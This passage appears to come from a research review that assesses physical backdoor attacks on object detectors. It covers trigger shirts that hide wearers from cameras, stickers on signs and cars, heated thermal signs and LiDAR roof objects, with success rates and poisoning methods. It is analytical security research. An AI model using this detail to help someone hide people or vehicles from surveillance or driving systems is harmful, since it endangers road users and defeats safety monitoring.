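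| Setting | YOLOv3 with 502 images | YOLOv3 with 552 images |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 80.8% (67.2%) | 90.5% (82.9%) |
| Corridor | 79.3% | 98.1% |
| Camera moving round the wearer | 100% | 100% |
| Open outdoor area | 94.0% (77.1%) | 99.3% (96.9%) |
| Car-park entrance | 84.5% (70.4%) | 100% (100%) |
| Basketball court | 76.4% (58.2%) | 100% (100%) |
| Average over 16 clips | 85.9% | 97.9% |

The largest gain came on the basketball court, where the wearer was farthest from the camera, and the gain at the dark car-park entrance was also large. This fits the explanation based on distance and light, but other factors must also have contributed. Without the extra images, the three clips from the court gave 99%, 72% and 58%, although Ma and colleagues list the same light and range of distances for all three. The clips differ in several ways, including how people move, so the study can't isolate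 the effect of any one factor.

The extra images also affect how far the headline figure of 98% applies to other places. Ma and colleagues don't say whether they chose the difficult conditions before or after seeing which test clips had failed. If they chose them after, they fitted the attack to these clips, and 86% would be a better guide to how well it would work in a new place. However, an attacker who can visit the new place beforehand could fit the attack to it in the same way.

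### New wearers and similar shirts

Ma and colleagues tested whether the backdoor worked only for the three volunteers in the training images. Five students stood side by side, one in the blue bear shirt and four in the same shirt in other colours, then swapped shirts but kept their positions, so that only the colours changed. CenterNet missed whoever was wearing the blue shirt and found the other four. It also missed a student who wore the shirt back to front, as long as the bear was in view. These are still pictures and the paper gives no success rate for them, but the videos with new wearers also suggest that the backdoor works for other people.

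A shirt that resembles the trigger can hide a wearer who has nothing to do with the attack. The researchers bought three other blue shirts with different patterns and filmed a short video of each. The backdoored detector missed the wearer in 0.42% of frames with the first shirt, 14.5% with the second and 0% with the third.

Ma and colleagues attribute the 14.5% to the cover samples, which showed the bear on shirts of other colours but included no blue shirts with other pictures. They expect that adding some would solve the problem, but they didn't test this. Two of the three shirts caused almost no misses, which suggests that ordinary photographs of people in blue had partly taught the detector to detect people in blue shirts without the bear.

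Three shirts are too few to estimate how often a stranger's clothes would set off the backdoor. Even occasional accidental triggering could expose the attack, because someone reviewing the footage may notice that the detector keeps missing a bystander in a blue shirt. It could also make the detector less reliable for people who happen to wear clothes similar to the trigger shirt.

### After the buyer trains the detector further

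Someone who downloads a backdoored detector may train it further before using it. Ma and colleagues tested this on CenterNet by adding two classes, elephants and stop signs. The new training set contained the VOC images, 300 COCO samples for each of the 20 existing classes, and 89 elephants and 69 stop signs. They trained for 50 passes with most of the network fixed and another 50 with all of it trainable.

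The average ASR fell from 98.95% to 78.54%, and the decline depended strongly on distance. In the four clips with the wearer within about two metres of the camera, CenterNet still missed the wearer in every frame. In the other 12 clips, filmed from farther away, the average dropped from 98.6% to 71.4%. The lowest ASR was 53%, in an outdoor clip where the wearer turns up to 90 degrees to the side.

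Perhaps the clean training weakened the detector's response to the trigger, so that only a large, sharp picture of the bear could still suppress the box. The earlier YOLOv3 results don't follow this pattern, since without the extra images two of the clips filmed within two metres were among its worst, though the wearer was turning in both.

The T-shirt hides its wearer in an average of 78% of frames. At 60 frames per second, CenterNet would still draw a box around the wearer in about 13 frames every second, which could be enough to set off an alarm that reacts to single detections. The test also covers only one detector and one way of training it further, so longer training or different images might weaken the backdoor more.

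### A face printed on a shirt

Qian and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the detector and then offers it for download. They used YOLOv5s, the second-smallest in a family of detectors from 2020, and a picture of a human face as the trigger. To poison the training data, they pasted the face onto people in COCO images and replaced those people's bounding boxes with zero-size ones.

The first of three stages of testing used digital images. With the face scaled to the size of each person, the backdoor hid 86% of people at a poisoning rate of 10%. When trained with faces of a fixed size, from 20 to 120 pixels across, it hid only 31% to 50%.

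The attack also worked at poisoning rates below 10%. The ASR was 58% at a rate of 1%, 78% at 2% and 85% at 5%, and it rose only to 90% at a rate of 50%. Qian and colleagues define the rate as a share of boxes rather than images, so these poisoning rates aren't directly comparable with the 3.5% for the bear shirt.

Real cameras also add blur, noise and changing light, which can make the trigger unrecognisable. Qian and colleagues therefore added a second phase of training, in which they first looked for the disturbance most likely to break the backdoor:

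$$\Delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\Delta}\left[L_v(\hat{x}+\Delta,\hat{x})-L_y(\hat{x}+\Delta,y)\right]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is an image with the trigger and $\Delta$ is a change to the trigger's pixels. The term $L_v$ measures how far the change moves the detector's internal features from those of the undisturbed image. The term $L_y$ is the ordinary detection loss against the true annotation $y$, which includes a box for the person. This loss is low when the detector finds the person, so subtracting it favours changes that make the hidden person reappear.

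The training program then adjusts the detector's weights $\theta$ to hide the person in spite of the disturbance:

$$\hat{\theta}_R=\arg\min_{\theta}\ L_B\left(F_\theta(\hat{x}+\Delta^{*}),\hat{y}\right)$$

The poisoned annotation is $\hat{y}$, and $L_B$ measures how far the detector's output $F_\theta$ is from it. This is adversarial training, which normally makes a model more robust against attacks but here makes the backdoor more robust.

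The table compares the detector before and after this second phase. The disturbances are digital effects applied to the images, and changes in colour saturation stand in for changes in light.

| Disturbance | ASR with scaled trigger | ASR with scaled trigger and noise training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| Random noise, variance 0.3 | 58.7% | 82.1% |
| Moderate motion blur | 76.3% | 81.5% |
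| Strong motion blur | 21.2% | 34.1% |
| Heaviest rain | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Saturation at 20% of normal | 25.4% | 45.1% |
| Saturation at 120% of normal | 16.0% | 38.0% |

The second phase helped most against random noise and changes in saturation. Both versions failed under strong blur because too little of the face was left to recognise. Success with mild noise is weak evidence of how they would perform with a bad camera, where blur, low light and small figures occur together.

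Qian and colleagues next put the shirt on computer-generated people, which let them vary one condition at a time. As a baseline, they used their own version of the earlier attack by Chan and colleagues.

| Condition | Clean YOLOv5s | Baseline attack | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres away | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 7 metres away | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| 12 metres away | 8% | 13% | 79% |
| Facing the camera | 0% | 92% | 100% |
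| Turned by 30 degrees | 0% | 21% | 75% |
| Turned by 60 degrees | 0% | 4% | 29% |

These tests isolate distance and angle, unlike the bear-shirt clips. Scaling the trigger and training against noise largely solved the distance problem, at least up to 12 metres, but not the angle problem. Success also fell in very bright light, from 96% at a medium setting to 58% at the brightest. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/24, so each probably comes from only 24 images, and a difference of one or two images shouldn't count for much.

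For the last stage, they printed the face on a real T-shirt and filmed nine videos with a phone, three in a corridor and six on a rooftop in sun and rain.

| Setting | Clean YOLOv5s | Baseline attack | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1.4% to 5.0% | 7.0% to 21.8% | 40.9% to 69.0% |
| Rooftop, sun | 0.6% to 3.7% | 3.5% to 5.3% | 35.9% to 62.6% |
| Rooftop, rain | 0.6% to 2.6% | 4.4% to 6.1% | 61.4% to 78.1% |

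Averaged over the nine videos, the clean detector missed the wearer in 2% of frames and the backdoored detector missed them in 60%. This comparison with a clean detector, which the bear-shirt study lacks, clearly shows that the backdoor caused most of the misses. Miss rates were highest in the rain, perhaps because the print was less likely to wash out in duller light, but three videos in each kind of weather are too few to confirm this.

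### Why the bear shirt did better

The two studies used different detectors, shirts and places, and nobody has tested both shirts on the same detector. Still, the way the attackers prepared the training images probably explains much of the difference between 60% and 98%.

Qian and colleagues trained their detector on photographs with a flat picture of a face pasted onto them. The training images didn't show the face on real cloth, with folds, shadows and printed colours, and the success rate fell from above 80% in digital tests to 60% on video. The bear-shirt detectors, by contrast, were trained on film frames of the actual shirt. *DETOUR* argues that cameras have difficulty capturing deliberately faint triggers at all.

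The triggers also differ in how much of the person they cover. A blue shirt still looks blue when the wearer turns sideways, but a face printed on the chest narrows and then disappears from view. Part of the bear must also stay visible, though the detector may need to see less of it if the surrounding colour already matches. This could explain why success rates were so high in the bear-shirt clips with turning wearers but fell to 29% at 60 degrees with the face. The difference could instead come from how frames were counted, which is unexplained.

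Ma and colleagues criticise the earlier study for filming mostly one person at a time, never changing the wearer and never testing a shirt with the same pattern in another colour. Without that colour test, the 60% could partly reflect a response to printed T-shirts in general. They also point out that Qian and colleagues needed to control the training.

### From short clips to a surveillance camera

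The bear-shirt study has more than 11,000 frames, but they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about two centimetres between frames, so if the detector misses the wearer in one frame, it will very likely miss them in the next.

A standard formula for clustered data gives a rough idea of how much information is left:

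$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ is the number of frames in each clip, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same clip. The 16 main clips that show the bear have about 10,700 frames, or about 670 per clip. These frames would be equivalent to about 160 independent observations if the correlation were 0.1, and 32 if it were 0.5. The study doesn't report the correlation, but the effective sample size is probably much closer to the number of clips than to the number of frames.

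The result is still strong when counted by clips instead of frames. Including the cafeteria, 18 clips show the bear, and none of the three detectors found the wearer in more than 18% of frames in any of them. If the attack failed in a share $q$ of all comparable situations, the chance of seeing no failure in 18 randomly sampled clips would be $(1-q)^{18}$, which is about 5% when $q$ is 15%. So even with a random sample, a failure in one situation out of seven would be compatible with the results. These clips aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose the places, several clips share a location, and at least some share the same people.

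The camera position is a bigger problem. A camera mounted four metres up looks down at the chest of someone five metres away at an angle of about 28 degrees, which rises to more than 50 degrees at two metres. Looking from above shortens the print just as turning sideways narrows it. In the virtual tests with the face, a turn of 30 degrees cut success to 75% and a turn of 60 degrees cut it to 29%, so a high camera might cause a similar loss. The comparison is only suggestive, because the wearer's head and hair can also cover the print from above, while a blue shirt might remain recognisable.

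Ma and colleagues come closest to such a view at the car-park entrance, where they imitated a surveillance camera. The ramp slopes at 15 degrees and its lower end is about eight metres away, so people start roughly two metres below the entrance, and a camera at the top would look slightly down on them. The 100% result there is encouraging for an attacker, but a ceiling camera would look down much more steeply.

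Neither study tests heavy compression or low resolution. Compression removes fine detail first, so it would probably damage the bear image before the blue color. The closest evidence comes from the printed-face attack, where strong blur reduced success to about a third even after noise training.

The detectors are also old, dating from 2018 to 2020. In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues tested DINO, a newer transformer detector, but their physical tests used traffic signs rather than people.

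The newest work on views from above and longer recordings concerns adversarial clothing, which needs no backdoor. In *VFACamou* (2026), a drone filmed someone in a printed shirt and trousers while the angle, distance and posture changed. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that patterns optimised frame by frame fail to keep people hidden throughout long walking videos, and they optimise over whole sequences instead. Neither result transfers directly to a backdoor, because the detector hasn't learned to respond to those clothes. The two papers do identify conditions in which trigger shirts are still untested. The longest bear-shirt clip, for example, lasts 22 seconds.

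Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Ma and colleagues have released their dataset, so other researchers could train current detectors on the same images and compress the test clips to the quality of a typical surveillance recording. Testing a view from above would require new footage.

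## Can vehicles be hidden from road and drone cameras?

A backdoor can make vehicles disappear from edited image files, but there is much less evidence from real cameras for vehicles than for people. Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested driving scenes and Raj and Arora (2025) tested buses, both with triggers pasted into the images. The best filmed evidence is for traffic signs, and it applies to vehicles only indirectly. Stickers on signs and cars are filmed by the same cameras, in the same light and at the same distances, but a sign is small and flat and has a standard design.

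### Signs from a car, cars from a drone

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, tested several detector designs on footage from moving cars and drones. They recorded 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames, in sun and shade and at different times of day. Some of the videos contained no trigger.

For the signs, Doan and colleagues mounted a phone on a car's dashboard and drove past at 30 to 80 km/h, filming from 10 to 60 metres away at a resolution of 3840 by 2160 pixels. For the vehicles, they fixed a GoPro to a drone that flew at about 20 km/h, 20 metres above moving cars, and filmed at 1920 by 1440. They used four physical triggers:

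| Trigger | Where it was | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Post-it note | High or low on a sign, in both places, or just outside it | Dashboard phone |
| Flower sticker | Bottom of a sign | Dashboard phone |
| Target sticker | Top of a car | Drone |
| RGB (red, green and blue) sticker | Top of a car | Drone |

In the demonstration videos of disappearance, the detector misses six kinds of sign when the trigger is present, including stop, give way and 80 km/h signs. None of these videos shows a vehicle disappearing. In the videos of misclassification, the detector labels eight kinds of sign as 110 km/h limits and cars as motorcycles. It still draws a box around a car it labels as a motorcycle, so a system that brakes for any vehicle could still react.

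### Why a pasted trigger may fail on film

Doan and colleagues' main finding, from August 2024, was that the attacks weren't effective on real footage when they poisoned the training images in the usual way, by pasting in digital triggers. The same kind of poisoning does work against image classifiers.

A pasted square has sharp edges, the same colour and often the same position in every image. A detector can learn to rely on any of these features, but few of them stay the same when a camera films a real object. A Post-it note looks darker under a tree than in direct sun, its apparent shape changes as the car drives past, and the camera blurs and compresses the image. One object usually fills most of a classifier's image, but a detector may have to recognise the trigger on a sign that takes up less than a hundredth of the frame.

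Doan and colleagues developed a method called MORPHING to close this gap. According to Dunnett and colleagues, it divides a training image into a grid and inserts objects into empty cells, using images of real triggers from a separate collection. *CIS-BA* adds that the method simulates changes in the trigger's geometry to generate many samples. For a disappearance backdoor, the inserted objects presumably have no bounding boxes, so the detector learns to treat them as background. One street photograph can then provide several poisoned examples, so nobody has to film a sticker at every distance.

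Doan and colleagues report that MORPHING was very successful with physical triggers, even when the poisoned images had correct annotations or an invisible trigger. Dunnett and colleagues object that the method needs a separate collection of objects to insert and scenes with enough empty space for them.

### The same sign videos with other attacks

In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues used the videos to compare several disappearance attacks. They trained FCOS (2019), Faster R-CNN (2015), DINO (2022) and YOLOv5 (2020) on photographs of signs with a blue square pasted in, then tested them on filmed signs with the blue Post-it. Their own attack, BadDet+, adds a penalty for detecting triggered objects, so the attacker must control the training. The table gives the ASR on film, averaged over three trigger placements (high on the sign, low on it, and both).

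| Detector | BadDet+ | Deleted boxes | Zero-size boxes | MORPHING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.6% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 62.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| DINO | 85.2% | 70.3% | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.6% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 50.7% |

BadDet+ hid 93% to 98% of signs in the digital tests and 60% to 85% on film. Its success rate fell by 13 percentage points on DINO, 27 on YOLOv5, 33 on Faster R-CNN and 34 on FCOS. The filmed rates are still high enough to matter, since even in the weakest result the detector missed more than half of the signs with the trigger.

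The comparison doesn't include a clean detector, but two of the Faster R-CNN results give a rough baseline. Neither deletion nor zero-size boxes produced a working backdoor, and the detector missed only 0.5% of the signs. Nearly all of the 62% it missed with BadDet+ must therefore be due to the backdoor. The baseline is less certain for the other detectors, because their lowest figures may include ordinary misses.

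The Post-it's appearance may not be the only reason the backdoor succeeds less often on video. The videos also show different places from the training photographs and were shot with different cameras. Pasting the digital square onto signs in the videos that Doan and colleagues recorded without a trigger would separate the two effects. If the backdoor then worked as well as it did on the photographs, the physical trigger would be the cause of the lower success rates.

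Dunnett and colleagues also trained detectors with the square at random positions on the sign. In the filmed tests, where the Post-it was in the same places as before, the ASR of BadDet+ rose by 1 to 3 points on three detectors and fell by 8 on DINO. An attacker could therefore give up control over a sticker's exact position with little loss of success on most of these detectors.

Luo and colleagues, who introduced zero-size boxes, claimed in 2022 that their attack worked in physical settings, based on photographs of a few objects. It hid between 0.5% and 38% of the filmed signs. Deleting boxes, which requires only altering the data, did far better on DINO, hiding 70% of signs. That is more than BadDet+ hid from any of the other three detectors.

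In the digital tests, MORPHING's ASR was 13% on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, 64% on DINO and 54% on YOLOv5. On film, it never dropped by 10 points or more, and it rose slightly on FCOS. Deletion's ASR fell much more, from 59% to 15% on FCOS and from 65% to 36% on YOLOv5. MORPHING therefore seems to narrow the gap between digital and physical triggers, as its designers intended. In this comparison, however, it often failed to install a strong backdoor in the first place, and raising the poisoning rate hardly helped.

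Its better results also came with a drop in mAP on clean images, from 59.3 to 41.4 for DINO and from 60.9 to 45.6 for YOLOv5, which a buyer would notice. Dunnett and colleagues had changed MORPHING to hide any kind of sign, which may have weakened it, so their figures don't refute what Doan and colleagues reported for the original version.

### Wrong labels on filmed signs

A high success rate for misclassification is weak evidence that the same detector can be made to miss an object. Dunnett and colleagues counted how often the detector gave a filmed sign the false label and how often it still reported the correct one. A detector can do both at once by drawing two boxes round the same sign.

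The next table shows these two rates for MORPHING and for ordinary relabelling, which pastes the trigger onto a sign and changes the sign's class in the annotation. The trigger was again in fixed positions.

| Detector | Relabelling: false label | Relabelling: correct label | MORPHING: false label | MORPHING: correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1% | 99.0% | 75.7% | 84.0% |
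| DINO | 79.8% | 22.2% | 42.1% | 34.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1% | 21.8% | 73.7% | 30.1% |

After relabelling, Faster R-CNN gave 94% of the signs the attacker's label, but it also gave the correct label 99% of the time. Deleting boxes made it miss 0.5% of the signs. On DINO and YOLOv5, relabelling suppressed the correct label on nearly four signs in five. That is closer to what a disappearance attack has to do, but the detectors still reported that something was present.

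These results also make the negative finding by Doan and colleagues look too broad. Relabelling uses only pasted triggers and altered annotations, yet the false label appeared on about 80% or more of the filmed signs for every detector. The false label also appeared more often than with MORPHING. One possible reason is that Dunnett and colleagues scaled the square to each sign, and a plain blue square resembles a blue Post-it more closely than an elaborate pattern resembles its printed copy. The negative finding holds up better for disappearance, because deleting boxes worked well on film against only one of the four detectors.

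### Why vehicles differ from people

Ma and colleagues found that a trigger T-shirt kept working as its wearer moved, turned and changed distance, but a sticker on a car has disadvantages that a shirt doesn't, mainly its small size. A square sticker 10 centimetres wide covers about 0.4% of the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, while a T-shirt may cover a third of the person wearing it. The same sticker would cover nearly 3% of a sign 60 centimetres square, so tests on signs may overstate how well stickers work on vehicles.

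Road cameras also need to detect objects from farther away. As in the calculation for the bear on the T-shirt, the width of a flat object in pixels is approximately

$$n=\frac{W s}{2d\tan(\theta/2)}$$

where $W$ is the width of the image in pixels, $s$ is the width of the object, $d$ is its distance and $\theta$ is the horizontal angle that the camera takes in. Suppose a dashboard camera takes in 60 degrees and records 3,840 pixels across, like the phone in the sign videos. The detector then reduces each frame to a width of 640 pixels, a common setting.

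| Distance | Sticker in the original frame | Sticker after reduction | Car after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 33 pixels | 5.5 pixels | 100 pixels |
| 60 m | 5.5 pixels | 0.9 pixels | 17 pixels |

At 60 metres, the sticker is smaller than one pixel, while the car is still 17 pixels wide and a good detector may find it. At about 14 metres, the sticker falls below four pixels, the smallest trigger Dunnett and colleagues used in their digital tests. Doubling the input width would move that limit to 28 metres.

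A car travelling at 80 km/h needs nearly 60 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared. If a vehicle with this sticker is stopped on the road ahead, the detector has many frames to find it before the trigger becomes visible. The T-shirt tests with the bear, by contrast, stayed within about 10 metres of the camera.

Motion blur causes the opposite problem and is worst at close range. When a camera moves forward at speed $v$, a stationary object at a distance $X$ to the side shifts across the image during the exposure time $t$ by about

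$$\frac{fXvt}{d^2}$$

pixels, where $f=W/(2\tan(\theta/2))$ is the focal length in pixels, here 3,325. Take a parked car three metres to the side, a speed of 80 km/h and an exposure of a hundredth of a second. The shift is 22 pixels at 10 metres, two thirds of the sticker's width, but only 0.6 pixels at 60 metres. The sticker is therefore large but smeared when the parked car is near, and sharp but tiny when it is far away. At night, when exposures are longer, the blur gets worse. A vehicle in the same lane at nearly the same speed causes much less blur, because it hardly moves relative to the camera.

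A car's rigid surface helps the attacker because a sticker on a car door keeps its shape, whereas a T-shirt folds and stretches. Only perspective, light and reflections change how the sticker looks in the camera image. But a single sticker can't be seen from every direction. One on the roof may be visible to a drone but not to the dashboard camera of the car behind.

A drone probably has a better view than a road camera of a trigger on a vehicle's roof. If the drone stays 20 metres above the road and its camera points straight down, the sticker faces the camera and stays about the same size in the image. With a 90-degree field of view, a frame 1,920 pixels wide shows 48 pixels per metre, so a 30-centimetre sticker would be about 14 pixels wide. If the frame were reduced to 640 pixels wide, the sticker would still be almost five pixels wide. This may be one reason why the backdoor worked on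 cars in the drone footage, although it made the detector mislabel them, not miss them.

### Training on a mug from every side

*DETOUR* (April 2026) pastes pictures of a mug into the training images at varying angles, sizes and positions so that the detector learns to recognise the mug from different views. The attacker supplies the finished model and controls the whole training process.

The researchers tested six kinds of attack on DETR (2020) using COCO. Two of them make objects disappear, either those of a chosen class or everything in the image. For these two, the researchers poisoned 70% of the training images, which only someone in charge of the training could easily hide.

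The results for an older attack show why it helps to vary the patch's position during training. That attack was trained with the patch always in the same place. When the patch was in that place during tests too, the two disappearance attacks succeeded 96.7% and 99.6% of the time. Averaged over positions across the image, their success rates were only 16.2% and 9.7%. Enlarging the patch from 50 to 70 pixels in the original place reduced the rates much less, to 87.5% and 98.2%.

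Training with the trigger in more positions makes the backdoor work in more of the image, but the improvement is greatest near those positions. In a preliminary test of a backdoor that changes labels, alternating the trigger between two positions instead of keeping it in one corner raised the average success rate over the whole image from 5.9% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the two positions chosen. A sticker on a moving vehicle can appear almost anywhere in the frame, so a backdoor that works in only a few places would often fail.

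Over all six attacks, *DETOUR* reports that it improves on earlier methods by 36.6% with the trigger in its usual place and by 70.8% across positions. These figures include attacks that cause wrong labels or false objects, so they don't show how much disappearance improved. They come from photographs with the mug pasted in, not footage of a real mug.

The trigger could work much less well on film than when pasted into pictures. The standard trigger was 50 pixels wide in a 640 by 640 image. With the 60-degree camera from the earlier example, a real mug 10 centimetres wide would have to be about a metre away to appear that size. At 10 metres, it would be between five and six pixels wide. The researchers set a minimum size for the mug in training because detectors shrink an image repeatedly as they process it, and very small triggers get lost. Showing the mug from every side solves the problem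 of angle, but not the loss of detail at a distance.

### Using the relation between two objects

*CIS-BA* (December 2025) avoids small triggers because its detectors respond to the arrangement of a person under an umbrella, rather than to a pattern on either. Seen from 17 metres by the same 60-degree camera, a metre-wide umbrella would still be about 33 pixels wide after the frame is reduced to 640 pixels, compared with about three pixels for the 10-centimetre sticker.

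The arrangement also survives changes in distance. In box coordinates, the rule that the person's head must be level with the umbrella is

$$y_{\text{umbrella, top}}<y_{\text{person, top}}<y_{\text{umbrella, bottom}}$$

If the distance doubles, all three coordinates, measured from the centre of the image, shrink by about half, but their order stays the same, so the trigger does too. The rule also doesn't depend on colour or texture, which makes it less sensitive to light than a printed pattern.

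The researchers trained on COCO and filmed their tests with an iPhone 13, recording nine videos with 17,100 frames in total. In the video with the longest range, from 1 to 17 metres, YOLOv3 missed the person in 98.3% of frames and YOLOv8 in 96.4%. They also tried to hide the person and the umbrella together, which worked in 95.4% of frames on YOLOv3. Huo and colleagues also use interactions between objects as triggers, and report that their attack, which can make objects disappear, works in physical environments.

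The video tests in *CIS-BA* use people and umbrellas, not vehicles, and a stationary camera. A car and an object attached to it could have an equally stable arrangement, but that arrangement might be less common in the training images, and the attacker relies on images already in the dataset. In a test of a backdoor that changes labels, the success rate levelled off once poisoned images exceeded 0.9% of the training set, or about 1,065 of COCO's 118,287 images.

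This requirement makes the attack harder to keep secret. An arrangement that appears in one in a hundred training images probably appears often in front of the finished system's cameras. With the umbrella backdoor, a detector could miss many pedestrians on a rainy day, and an operator who reviewed the footage would have a good chance of noticing. A rare arrangement would cause fewer accidental disappearances, but the attacker would have to add pictures of it to the training data.

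## Can a backdoor hide people and vehicles from thermal cameras and LiDAR?

A backdoor can hide cars from both thermal cameras and LiDAR, but it needs a different trigger from the printed shirts and stickers that work on ordinary cameras. With a real thermal camera, poisoned detectors missed cars near a heated sign 96% to 98% of the time. With a real LiDAR sensor, a bag on a car's roof hid the car in 96% of scans. None of these tests involved hiding a person.

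### What the two sensors record

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects give off and shows it as a grey image in which warmer surfaces usually look brighter. It doesn't record colour, and the bear on the blue T-shirt would be almost invisible to it because the print is nearly the same temperature as the cloth around it.

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out laser pulses and measures where they hit something. This produces a point cloud, a list of points that each have three coordinates and a number for the strength of the reflection. A car appears as a car-shaped cluster, and the detector draws a three-dimensional box around it. A sticker barely changes the cluster's shape, so its printed pattern has little effect, but the material of a flat object can still change how strongly it reflects the laser.

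### A heated sign

Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, made a thermal trigger by mounting an electric heater on a signboard for less than $5. They had also tried sheets of insulating cotton and plastic, but the heater gave them better control of the temperature, which they could change remotely. The sign looks the same to the eye whether it is hot or cold.

They measured how temperature relates to brightness in the thermal images and fitted the formula

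$$p=1.4221\times10^{-4}\,T^4-15.476$$

where $p$ is the pixel value from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and $T$ is the temperature, which has to be in degrees Celsius for the numbers to work. At 26.6 °C the sign has a value of about 56, and at 36.8 °C about 245. Surroundings at 32 °C would come out at 134, so a cool sign looks dark against them and a hot one bright.

Because the sign has an even temperature, a plain grey block can stand in for it in the training images. Yin and colleagues pasted a block onto each car, scaled to the car's size, and deleted the car's box. In digital tests in 2024, with 20% of the training images poisoned, the 2020 detector YOLOv5 missed 98.5% of the cars it had found without the trigger when the trigger was added. Average precision for cars on clean images fell by five points.

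Ma and colleagues point out that this poisoning rate is high. They needed only about 3% for the bear shirt. Yin and colleagues tried lower rates only with a backdoor that labels cars as people. It succeeded 53% of the time at a rate of 1%, 85% at 2% and 93% at 5%, so a hiding backdoor might also work with far fewer poisoned images.

The attacker can choose almost any temperature for the block. In the mislabelling tests, blocks from black to white all succeeded 97% to 98% of the time. A mid-grey block lowered the detector's average precision for people by ten points, while a black block lowered it by 0.1 points. Yin and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the small contrast between the mid-grey block and the object.

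A backdoor trained on one range of temperatures also responded to others more than half the time. To prevent this, the researchers added cover samples, in which the trigger has the wrong temperature and the car keeps its correct annotation. The attacker can then switch the backdoor on and off by heating the sign.

They also trained a version in which one roadside sign hides every car within a set distance of it in the image. This distance is larger when the sign is hot. The table shows how often YOLOv5 missed cars filmed with a real thermal camera in a car park and at an intersection.

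| Trigger | Cars missed as intended | Cars missed in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cool sign next to the car | 98.4% | 8.7% with a hot sign |
| Hot sign next to the car | 95.7% | 9.4% with a cool sign |
| Cool roadside sign, radius 400 pixels | 95.6% | 6.6% outside the radius |
| Hot roadside sign, radius 600 pixels | 97.9% | 6.4% outside the radius |

When the same sign was next to a car but at the wrong temperature, it hid fewer than one car in ten. This is a good control because it shows that the sign was not simply blocking the camera's view.

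The results for roadside signs are harder to generalise. The images are 1,420 by 1,080 pixels, so a circle with a radius of 600 pixels is wider than the picture is high. The sign and the camera also stayed in the same place, so the test can't show whether the effect would move with the sign to another part of the picture. Yin and colleagues trained and tested their clean comparison detector on frames from the same scenes, and probably did the same with the backdoored ones. If so, it is less certain that the backdoors would work in a new place.

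They also hid only cars. Raj and Arora's patch made a detector miss people in thermal images, but they pasted it into the image files. Someone would still have to build a real object with the same heat pattern.

### A bag on the roof

A LiDAR trigger can be an ordinary object if it is large enough to produce a recognisable cluster of points. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used a 1.1 by 0.8 by 0.5 metre cargo bag and an exercise ball 80 centimetres across. They put the object on the roof of a car, where the car's body doesn't block the laser.

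To find the best spot for the trigger on the car's roof, the researchers trained their own copy of the detector and looked for the position where the trigger most changed the detector's internal features for the car. The attacker therefore needs to know which type of detector the victim uses. The researchers then added simulated points for the trigger to the training scans and deleted the bounding-box labels of the cars carrying it.

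In 2022 digital tests on KITTI with 14% of the scans poisoned, a ball in the best position hid 92% of cars from PIXOR, a LiDAR detector from 2018, while a ball placed at random on the roof hid 74%. A ball half as wide hid only 71%, even in the best position. The attack hid 83% of cars from PointPillars (2019) and 63% from VoxelNet (2018).

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to keep the boxes of all real cars. They create a "fake car", a cluster of points that the detector processes much like a car but that doesn't look like one to a person. If $v$ is the real car and $v_f$ the fake one, they minimise

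$$D\big(f(x),f(x_f)\big)-\lambda\,d(v,v_f)$$

Here $x$ is the scan with the real car and $x_f$ is the same scan with the fake one in its place. The first term measures how much the detector's features differ between the two scans, the second measures how different the clusters look, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. The fake cars carry the trigger, have no boxes and are placed where the surrounding points are about equally dense.

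Fifty people who had to mark all the vehicles in such scans recognised the fake cars only 13.5% of the time. That shows the clusters don't look like cars, as intended, but an inspector looking for tampering might still notice the same odd cluster in many scans.

For the physical tests, Zhang and colleagues mounted a LiDAR sensor on a car and drove it towards a black Honda sedan, from 30 metres away to 5. The table shows the ASR against PIXOR for both poisoning methods.

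| Object on the Honda's roof | Scans | Deleted boxes | Fake cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag | 187 | 96% | 94% |
| Cargo bag, 10 cm to one side | 427 | 92% | 89% |
| Cargo bag, Honda moving | 256 | 95% | 93% |
| Cardboard box instead of the bag | 194 | 76% | 68% |
| Suitcase instead of the bag | 191 | 76% | 65% |
| Exercise ball | 130 | 97% | 89% |
| Exercise ball, another car passing | 177 | 92% | 90% |

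The detector still found the passing car. Each figure covers a whole approach, so the results don't show whether the attack was weaker at 30 metres than at 5. There is also no figure for how often a clean detector misses the Honda with a bag on its roof, and the unusual shape may account for some of the misses.

The cardboard box and the suitcase weren't in the training data, yet each hid the car about three quarters of the time. This makes the attack easier to carry out, but it could also make it easier to discover. Many families carry luggage on the roof, and people would soon notice a detector that missed their cars.

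### A painted plate on the rear window

*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer attack with a much smaller trigger. The researchers painted a 20 by 30 centimetre metal plate with titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, and disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sign. The plate goes on the rear window, where it stands out because glass returns few laser points.

Titanium dioxide scatters laser light in all directions, so some of it reaches the sensor from almost any angle. Polished metal reflects light mostly in one direction and can look dark to LiDAR from the side. To give the simulated plate a realistic brightness, the researchers averaged a standard model of rough surfaces over all angles:

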